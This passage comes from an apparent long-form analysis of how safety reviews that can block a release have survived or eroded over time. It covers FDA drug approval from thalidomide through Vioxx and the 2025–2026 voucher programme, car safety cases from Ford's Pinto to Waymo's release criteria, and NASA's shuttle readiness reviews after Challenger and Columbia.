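Kelsey got around the law's 60-day limit by replying each time that the application was incomplete, so every new submission restarted the 60 days. She had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects and didn't need any, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and its studies did not. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe malformations.

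Kelsey's memory of the poisonous elixir may have helped as well as the law. As a student in Chicago, she had worked under the pharmacologist E. M. K. Geiling, whose laboratory investigated the elixir in 1937. Her memories would have been of little use without the power to refuse approval, which the agency's other reviewers also had. People who think lessons are forgotten over time could still argue that the approval requirement worked after 22 years because one reviewer remembered why it existed.

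The approval requirement covered sales but not experimental use, so the company could give doctors "investigative samples" to hand to patients. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates that these samples, along with tablets some mothers got overseas, led to 17 births with deformities in the United States. The worldwide total was more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing. His bill was in trouble until 15 July 1962, when a newspaper reported Kelsey's refusal. President Kennedy signed the amendments 87 days later. According to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the near disaster helped pass a bill that was already pending.

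The approval requirement kept a dangerous drug off the market for more than a year and a half, but this did not persuade Congress to strengthen it. Kelsey's decision looked like an ordinary delay until the harm to children abroad showed what it had prevented. If every country had refused thalidomide, nobody would have known that refusing it had averted a disaster, and the company could have kept complaining that an official was being stubborn.

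The amendments closed the gap by giving the agency control over trials in patients. They also stopped drugs from going on sale just because the reviewers had run out of time.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx, made by Merck, on 21 May 1999. It appealed mainly because it damaged the stomach less than older painkillers. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that by then more than 80 million patients had taken it and annual sales had passed $2.5 billion.

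Trials before approval can easily miss a danger of this kind. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has a heart attack each year and a drug raises the risk by a third. In a trial with 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 off it, about 13 patients on the drug and 10 off it would have heart attacks over a year, a difference that chance often produces. If ten million people then took the drug, it would cause about 33,000 extra heart attacks a year. Heart attacks are also common enough that no single doctor would notice the extra ones, whereas the malformations from thalidomide were so rare that a cluster stood out.

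The warning came from a trial called VIGOR, which Merck completed in March 2000. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks. Because no group took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, but Merck preferred the explanation that naproxen prevented them.

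For naproxen to account for the whole difference, it would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, a large effect for a drug nobody had thought of as heart medicine. A later study of 1.4 million patients by the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues instead linked naproxen to a higher risk. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study* reports that people on naproxen had a 14 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease than people on other drugs of the same type, and people on Vioxx had a 34 per cent higher risk.

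The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and put them to its advisers in February 2001. The label did not change until April 2002, partly for legal reasons. Before approval the agency could refuse to let the drug be sold, but afterwards it had to negotiate the wording of the label with the company, and its only strong threat was to take the drug off the market. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told the Senate that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

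Merck withdrew Vioxx after a three-year trial of whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than those on a placebo (PBS, 2004), a difference that naproxen could not explain. Merck gave up this very profitable drug without an order from the regulator, but it did so four and a half years after the first clear warning.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. In his November 2004 testimony, Graham estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, a figure he called extremely conservative. The study of 1.4 million patients, published two months later, suggested 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of coronary heart disease. Both estimates apply the risk seen in one group of patients to everyone who took the drug, and the second counts a broader class of illness. The lowest estimate is more than 250 times the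 number of deaths from the elixir, but it includes patients who survived.

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, less than two years of peak Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to promoting the drug for a use that the FDA had not yet approved, paid another $950 million, and accepted closer government oversight of its marketing. That oversight is the best-documented change inside the company, and it concerned how Merck promoted drugs. There is no comparable public record of a new internal review with the power to stop a drug.

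Congress responded in September 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act came three years after Vioxx was withdrawn and seven and a half years after the VIGOR trial. It lets the FDA order a company to run further studies after approval, change a drug's label or restrict how doctors prescribe a risky drug. The act left the review before sale mostly unchanged, which makes some sense, because a stricter review might still have missed the danger. But it also renewed the review deadlines under which the FDA had approved Vioxx.

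### Deadlines and thinner evidence

That system dates from 1992. Drug companies pay fees, the FDA uses them to hire reviewers, and in return it promises to decide on most applications by a set date. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the target as deciding on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

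The fees paid for more reviewers, so a faster review was not necessarily a weaker one. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues examined the deadlines and found that approvals bunched up just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 27.8, because so few drugs are ever withdrawn.

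The FDA disputed the result at once and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found the same bunching and again linked it to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then challenged that analysis too in *Time Enough for Safety*.

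Deadlines plausibly let some unsafe drugs through, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and are still under review when the deadline approaches. But then the most difficult drugs should miss the deadline and have the most problems, and the drugs that got extra time seem to have had fewer. Carpenter's team did not want to go back to slow reviews. They argued, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would be as efficient without the added risk.

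The case for calling accelerated approval a weakening is stronger. The FDA introduced it in 1992, under pressure from AIDS patients who could not wait for long trials. A drug for a serious illness can go on sale if it improves a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement such as tumour size that researchers expect to predict real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Accelerated approval lets reviewers accept less evidence before sale while the risk of selling a useless drug remains, so it counts as a weakening even though many patients wanted it and some gained from it.

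More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have received accelerated approval, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of these approvals were later withdrawn. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumour growth. The confirmatory trial did not show that women taking it lived longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for twelve years before the FDA withdrew it in 2023 for lack of benefit.

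The most disputed case is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail, then reported that one of them had shown a small benefit. In November 2020, none of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that this trial was good enough evidence. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it cleared a protein from the brain, and three of the advisers resigned. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* found that when the FDA disagrees with its advisers, it is usually more cautious than they are, so this approval was unusual. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

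In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made it easier to remove failed drugs from the market. A few embarrassing approvals and a public dispute among experts were enough to prompt this reform without a mass poisoning, although it was much smaller than the reforms of 1938 and 1962.

### Staff cuts and faster-review vouchers

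In 2025 the FDA did the reverse of what Carpenter's team had recommended. In April it cut about 3,500 jobs, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. In June the commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers for selected companies and promised them a decision in one or two months. Drugs could qualify by serving "national priorities", which included affordability and moving production to the United States.

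The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that voucher drugs must meet the usual legal requirements and that the agency's ordinary drug centres decide whether to approve them. But current and former staff told the Associated Press that a committee of senior officials voted on approvals and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*).

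The FDA's review of an Eli Lilly obesity pill shows how the pressure worked. The agency normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete before the review begins. Lilly asked for one week, and they agreed on two weeks. Data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and when reviewers objected, a senior official reportedly told them that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. This account comes from anonymous staff, and a spokesman said that reviewers may adjust timelines as needed. If it is accurate, the check became weaker in practice without any change to the written rule, much as it did in the heater firm's laboratory.

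George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the programme because he doubted it was legal. The job then passed to Sara Brenner, the deputy commissioner, who also declined after looking into the law. A third official agreed to do it. The agency also delayed two voucher drugs, partly because of safety concerns that included a patient's death.

Makary resigned in May 2026, and no company has received a voucher since. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the programme after 22 vouchers and 12 approvals. The health department says the programme continues. Career scientists again set the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that the government chose Brenner at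 the end of November to lead the agency as acting commissioner.

### Why the gate has lasted

The record for the three drugs looks like this:

| Entry | Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 100 deaths, autumn 1937 | Birth defects, mostly abroad, linked to the drug in late 1961 | Heart attacks; VIGOR in March 2000, withdrawal in September 2004 |
| Gate adopted | Proof of safety before sale, June 1938 (external, can block) | Proof of effectiveness and control of trials, October 1962 (external, can block) | Powers over drugs already on sale, September 2007 (not a release gate) |
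| First documented weakening | 1992 if deadlines let unsafe drugs through, otherwise 2025 | Accelerated approval, 1992 | Possibly the loss of safety-monitoring staff, April 2025 |
| Cause of the weakening or survival | Demand for speed; survived because the law stayed in force | Patients who could not wait for long trials | Government job cuts |

The safety review therefore has a lifespan of 54 or 87 years, depending on how one reads the dispute over deadlines, and the effectiveness test has a lifespan of 30 years. Neither has come close to disappearing. The study of 146 firms showed that drug companies' own attention to safety rose and fell over much shorter periods.

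The law explains much of this. Selling an unapproved drug is illegal, so a company can't overrule the reviewers as NASA's Administrator overruled the safety office in 2006. An official who signs an approval vouches that the drug meets the legal standard, and may face an investigation or a lawsuit if it turns out to be dangerous. Tidmarsh and Brenner had that in mind when they refused. Because Makary created the vouchers without Congress, they had little protection once he left. Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer of the FDA, thinks the commissioner had the authority to create them, but he expected the next administration to be able to wipe them out "in a moment".

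The law also keeps the burden of proof on the drug company. At the heater firm, that burden shifted from the sales department to the engineer without anyone changing a rule. A drug company that submits weak studies doesn't get approval, regardless of how its last forty drugs turned out. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide for lack of evidence that it was safe, at a time when no reviewer could have proved it harmful.

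Because the law requires every company to test its drugs, a firm that tests thoroughly doesn't lose the market to one that skips the tests. Vouchers for faster review upset this balance. If one maker of an obesity pill gets a decision in two months and its rival waits ten, the rival has a strong reason to seek a voucher too, and to offer the government whatever earns one. The White House announced price cuts by Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, the two leading makers of obesity drugs, while FDA staff hurried to prepare vouchers for both.

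These reasons are hard to separate from the effect of repeated disasters. Congress returned to the drug laws after thalidomide and again after Vioxx, so the approval requirement has never gone much more than forty years without a scandal to renew support for it. Deadlines and accelerated approval both began during the longest gap between scandals, from 1962 to 2004, which gives some support to the view that lessons fade. Yet the approval requirement survived that whole period, and the retreat from vouchers in 2026 followed a change of leadership rather than a mass poisoning.

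The statute does not protect the number or experience of the reviewers. The FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). An agency can stop a bad scheme within months but may need years to replace reviewers who can spot what is missing from an application.

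## Cars: makers certify themselves

An American car maker can put a new model on sale without anyone's approval, whereas a drug company has to wait for the FDA. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for features such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, and makers certify that their own cars meet them. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the agency does not approve vehicles and that the law requires only that makers take "reasonable care" when they certify. The strictest review of a car before sale is usually the maker's own. NHTSA has run its own tests since 1968, and a maker must recall cars that breach a standard or have another safety defect.

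Congress created this system in 1966. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, but no single crash led to the law. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused makers of neglecting safety, and General Motors (GM) hired private detectives to investigate Nader. GM's president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966, and President Johnson signed the law that September. The scandal gave legislators a company to blame and prompted them to act, which decades of scattered deaths had not done.

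### The Ford Pinto

A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, because the standards cover only hazards that regulators have already dealt with. When Ford began selling the Pinto in 1970, no federal standard covered fuel leaks in rear-end collisions. The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where such a collision could crush and puncture it.

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the Ford Pinto notorious. The magazine reported that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because they were unprofitable according to an internal cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. The magazine estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people.

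The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford did analyze the costs and benefits, comparing a cost of $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all, with $49.5 million in benefits. It valued each life saved at $200,000, using NHTSA's own figures. But Ford wrote the analysis for NHTSA in 1973, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The analysis covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, not the Pinto in particular, and did not deal with rear-end collisions.

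NHTSA had counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions. Schwartz thought this count was far closer to the truth than the popular figures. The trade magazine WardsAuto repeated the old story, then reported his correction.

Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall safety record was ordinary for a small car, but that its record for fires in rear-end collisions was worse than average. Ford's own crash tests had shown fuel tanks leaking, yet the company put off cheap changes. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated Ford's recalls in the early 1970s, later wrote that he had voted against recalling the Pinto because the few reports of fires did not stand out among all the others.

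Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in June 1978, after NHTSA had provisionally found them defective. Ford called the recall voluntary, which shows how hard it can be to separate the voluntary and forced recalls that Haunschild and Rhee compared. Indiana then prosecuted Ford over a crash that killed three teenagers. According to Epstein, a law professor, Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles because of local prejudice. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

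The clearest lasting change was a federal standard that came before the recall. From the 1977 model year, new cars had to withstand a rear impact at 30 miles an hour without a serious fuel leak, and in 2003 NHTSA adopted a tougher test at 50. A lasting change in how Ford itself decided that a car was ready is much harder to find.

### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in some GM cars turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. According to International Business Times, GM acknowledged that some of its engineers knew of the problem as early as 2001. The company began recalling about 2.6 million cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

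GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why this took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. He found that staff had classed the stalling as a customer convenience problem because they did not realise that the airbags would fail too, so they weighed the cost of a repair as they would for a minor annoyance.

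*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes two committees that considered changes to cars in production. One included engineers from different parts of the vehicle so that they would notice when a fault in one part affected another. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* says that engineers presented solutions to two committees in November 2004, but nothing happened. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas on the "astonishing number of committees" that handled the ignition switch, none with an identifiable decision-maker. GM had plenty of reviews, but they could not block an unsafe design if nobody knew who had the authority to reject it.

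In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which misled later investigators. GM learned of the change only when an expert for a law firm suing the company X-rayed two switches, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Even then, nobody immediately told the recall committee about the deaths, and the committee waited several months to act.

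The regulator missed the defect too. NHTSA staff considered opening an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, complained that Valukas had neglected the death reports GM sent to NHTSA. The agency had asked for the records behind 17 of the 19 reports.

GM appointed a head of global vehicle safety in March 2014, started a programme for employees to report dangers, and gave recall decisions to a small group of senior executives. Fifteen employees left the company, according to Automotive World. A consent order with NHTSA required regular meetings and reports for up to three years, and a settlement with prosecutors added an independent monitor until 2018.

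Some of these changes outlasted the oversight. In its 2025 recall filings, GM still named the executive group as the body that decided on recalls. In August 2021, GM recalled every Chevrolet Bolt, about 140,000 electric cars, after battery fires that had killed nobody, and stopped selling the model for months.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Takata airbags had killed people in other companies' cars, but GM spent four years asking NHTSA to excuse it from recalling nearly six million trucks fitted with them, until the agency refused in November 2020. In April 2025, three months after NHTSA opened an investigation, GM recalled almost 600,000 trucks and SUVs with engines that could fail. All these decisions concerned vehicles already on the road. No public record shows how often GM's safety staff have delayed a new model, so it is easier to judge how well the reforms work for ordering recalls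 than for checking new models before release.

### Toyota's recalls and falsified tests

In August 2009 a runaway Lexus killed four people near San Diego. Toyota recalled millions of cars over the following months because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. It then appointed quality chiefs for each region, gave its American staff more say in recalls, and added about four weeks to the development of new models. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public, and accepted a monitor for three years.

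In March 2022, Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary, admitted falsifying data on emissions and fuel economy. Daihatsu, which makes small cars for the group, admitted rigging side-collision tests in April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward. That December, an outside committee reported 174 further irregularities, and Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. In some tests, staff had set off airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensors. Toyota itself admitted in June 2024 that it had broken the testing rules for seven models.

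Daihatsu's irregularities went back to 1989 and Hino's to at least 2003, so they did not begin because Toyota forgot the lessons of the 2009–10 recalls. The reforms of 2010 mostly concerned defects and customers' complaints, while the false data went into Japan's system of government approval, which was older than those reforms. That system had weakened in practice because reviewers received less real evidence than the rules required.

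Japan's transport ministry approves models before sale but relies heavily on the makers' own tests, so its approval can be only as strict as those tests. The committee at Daihatsu blamed extremely tight development schedules, the kind of pressure Rasmussen described. Some of Toyota's own breaches look more like normalization of deviance. In one rear-impact test, its staff used a heavier trolley than the rules specified, and the company argued that this made the test harsher.

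### Uber and Cruise

In driverless cars the maker's software also does the driving, so someone has to judge whether each new version is safe. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because Uber had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a permit. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Five days earlier Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had warned executives that the cars were routinely having accidents.

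The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also reduced the staff in each test car from two to one and had no dedicated safety division. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, put the second person back and began work on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its driverless-car business to Aurora, another company in the field, so there is no way to tell how long Uber would have kept up these precautions.

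GM controlled Uber's rival Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not been open about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless service nationwide.

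A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Five years after federal monitoring of GM ended, a company GM controlled had again failed to pass on bad news about a crash. Cruise replaced its leaders and hired a chief safety officer, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Both cases fit the view that firms become strict only after an accident, though neither business survived long enough to show whether it would have stayed strict.

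### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, which began as a project at Google, put its safety review in writing before it had a comparable accident. In October 2020, the month it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, it published a safety framework that included a Safety Board (Waymo, 2020). It added a safety case in March 2023, which *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes.

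*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release. One uses simulations to compare how the software and a model of a sober, attentive human driver handle conflicts caused by other road users. Another concerns the predicted rate of crashes at each level of severity. The rest cover matters such as traffic laws, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, hacking, and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

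The specialist in charge of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The company sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a bad result. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as a cap on mileage, a ban on driving in dense fog or a gradual rollout in each city.

All these people work for Waymo, and the company has not published numerical targets for the twelve criteria. The board weighs the criteria together, so failing one does not automatically stop a release. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a whole deployment. If so, the review has real power to stop a release. They do not give the date or the cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much Waymo gave up.

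### Waymo's record to late 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, with 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* notes that the comparison focuses on surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeway safety. A low average crash rate can also hide a particular mistake that the whole fleet repeats.

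One such mistake was passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo finished installing a software correction on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district then complained of five more incidents that month. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were arriving or leaving. NHTSA asked Waymo by email whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) but did not order it to, and Waymo declined.

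Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December after considering how often human drivers make the same mistake, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No collisions had occurred. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction. The problem had therefore outlasted a correction that Waymo believed made its cars better than human drivers. The correction may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and had nearly a year in which to make further mistakes.

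Waymo at first acted quickly on freeway problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes six cars that drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and freeway trips began to resume on 25 June with new software.

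The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. Another car then tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then left freeways in every other market too. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

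### What made Waymo careful

The four entries for Waymo differ from those for the older makers chiefly in the trigger:

| Entry | Ford | GM | Toyota | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pinto fires in the 1970s | Deaths from the switch, after signs in 2001 | Runaway cars, 2009 | No serious accident of its own |
| Gate adopted | Federal rear-impact standard, 1977 models (maker certifies) | Safety chief and executive recall group, 2014 (internal, mainly after sale) | Quality chiefs and longer development, 2010 (internal) | Safety Board approval, by October 2020 (internal, can block) |
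| First documented weakening | None; tightened in 2003 | None clearly shown | None clearly shown; falsified tests concerned an older gate | None clearly shown |
| Cause of the weakening or survival | Federal law | Federal oversight until 2018, then unclear | Unclear; tight schedules explain many of the falsified tests | Possibly its lead over rivals, and state permits |

Rivals' accidents cannot explain everything Waymo did. Waymo published its safety case about seven months before the Cruise collision. The death in Tempe, in the same metropolitan area as Waymo's service, may have influenced the company's 2020 framework. But John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had dropped a driver-assistance system for motorways around 2013, before either accident, after cameras showed employees napping and using their phones while the system drove. Tesla began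 selling a similar feature in 2015.

This is some of the best evidence so far that a firm can hold back a product because of near misses alone. But it is only the company's own account, and Google could easily give up a product it had not yet begun to sell. Later, Waymo could also have delayed without losing many passengers to rivals. According to Favarò and colleagues, it was the only company running driverless cars at scale in the United States in May 2025.

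State permits cannot explain the 2020 framework either, because Arizona required little more than a written declaration from companies. Permits mattered more in November 2026. In May Waymo had restricted its own cars a day after seven of them entered closed lanes, but in the autumn it kept driving on California's freeways after eight incidents in five weeks. Three more incidents in one day and the encounter with the police then led the DMV to ban its cars from those freeways. Waymo's reviewers may have found scattered incidents less alarming than a cluster, or trusted the new software too much. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, so Waymo's Safety Board can no longer return the cars to those roads by itself.

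## Aircraft and spacecraft: safety offices inside the builder

The flight readiness review process that kept the space shuttle Discovery on the ground in 2009 had also approved the last flights of Challenger and Columbia. NASA therefore had a way to stop a launch before either disaster, but the people who knew most about the danger had little power to use it.

### The review that approved Challenger

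The review worked upwards through four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's field centres then did the same, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme. About two weeks before launch, NASA's head of space flight chaired the final conference. A management team met again the day before launch to deal with anything new.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger, yet word of the main danger never reached senior managers. The danger was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. After hot gas badly damaged the seals on a flight in 1985, NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", meaning that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. But he could also waive the constraint, and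 he did so for six flights in a row. The senior managers at the final review didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's managers then reversed the company's position, and a NASA project manager decided not to tell the programme manager about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

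Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion the night before Challenger's launch. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress had required NASA to set up separate safety offices, but by 1986 they had become weak. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two of the field centres, safety staff worked for the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

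Part of this decline was deliberate. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and thought routine flights would need less checking. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center submitted a change that stopped most safety problems from being reported to the programme manager. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

### What became of the new safety office

The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986, less than six months after the accident. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office never had the authority the commission intended. It set policy and signed the certificate for each flight, but the field centres kept their own safety staff, and the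 programmes paid for them. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

The office was therefore weak from the start, and NASA then cut the workforce around it. In early 1991, less than three years after shuttle flights resumed, the agency set out to save 3 to 5 per cent of the shuttle budget each year. Some people thought that it had overreacted to Challenger and built up too many layers of inspection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the fall in the programme's purchasing power at about 40 per cent over a decade, and recorded these changes in its workforce:

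| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff | 26,310 | 15,744 |
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 |

A smaller workforce does not prove that the reviews were weaker. A 1994 study found that NASA had made its early savings mainly through efficiencies that did not significantly affect the programme. The evidence from 1996 is clearer. In February NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters back to Houston, which reversed one of the reforms made after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who then ran the programme from headquarters, called it "a safety issue" and resigned. (He returned in 2002 as head of safety, and was one of the two officials who declined to concur with the launch of July 2006.)

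That October, NASA signed a contract that gave one company, United Space Alliance, most of the work of preparing the shuttle, including many safety inspections. NASA cut the number of mandatory government inspections by more than half. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, but it could also keep 35 per cent of any savings. If a safety review counts as weakened once reviewers require less evidence, the post-Challenger reforms lasted about ten years.

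Outside advisers noticed the danger but disagreed about it. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended much less NASA oversight. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". Yet in November 1996 the same panel concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. After several close calls, a team warned in 1999 that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk. In July 2002 another group proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight.

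Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, and killed another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing. Foam had also struck a booster on a flight the previous October. NASA accepted a weak explanation of that strike at the next readiness review and did not discuss it at the review for Columbia.

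While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. Safety staff at meetings during the mission were largely silent. One safety official in Houston advised the shuttle programme, represented the centre and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and it had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of them.

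### The technical authority after Columbia

Warwick reported that the board had "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". So besides a change in attitudes, the board wanted an independent engineering authority that would set technical requirements, verify that each shuttle was ready for launch, and have sole power to waive a requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In a transcript published by the Department of Energy, one of the investigators said that a more detailed analysis of the foam might have shown how serious the problem was. Having to request waivers from a separate body gives a programme a reason to do that analysis.

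NASA gave its chief engineer this role in late 2004, about 21 months after the accident, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business*. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists other reforms, including giving the head of safety more authority and moving shuttle management back to headquarters. But in August 2005, members of a group that had checked NASA's preparations to fly again wrote that the old organisational problems were "still pervasive" (SpaceRef).

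The independent authority did not last long in its original form. Michael Griffin became NASA's Administrator in April 2005, and after the first return flight that summer he and the chief engineer moved the authority into the field centres' existing engineering departments. This was a partial retreat, because the engineers still did not report to the shuttle programme but worked alongside people who had to get shuttles ready on time.

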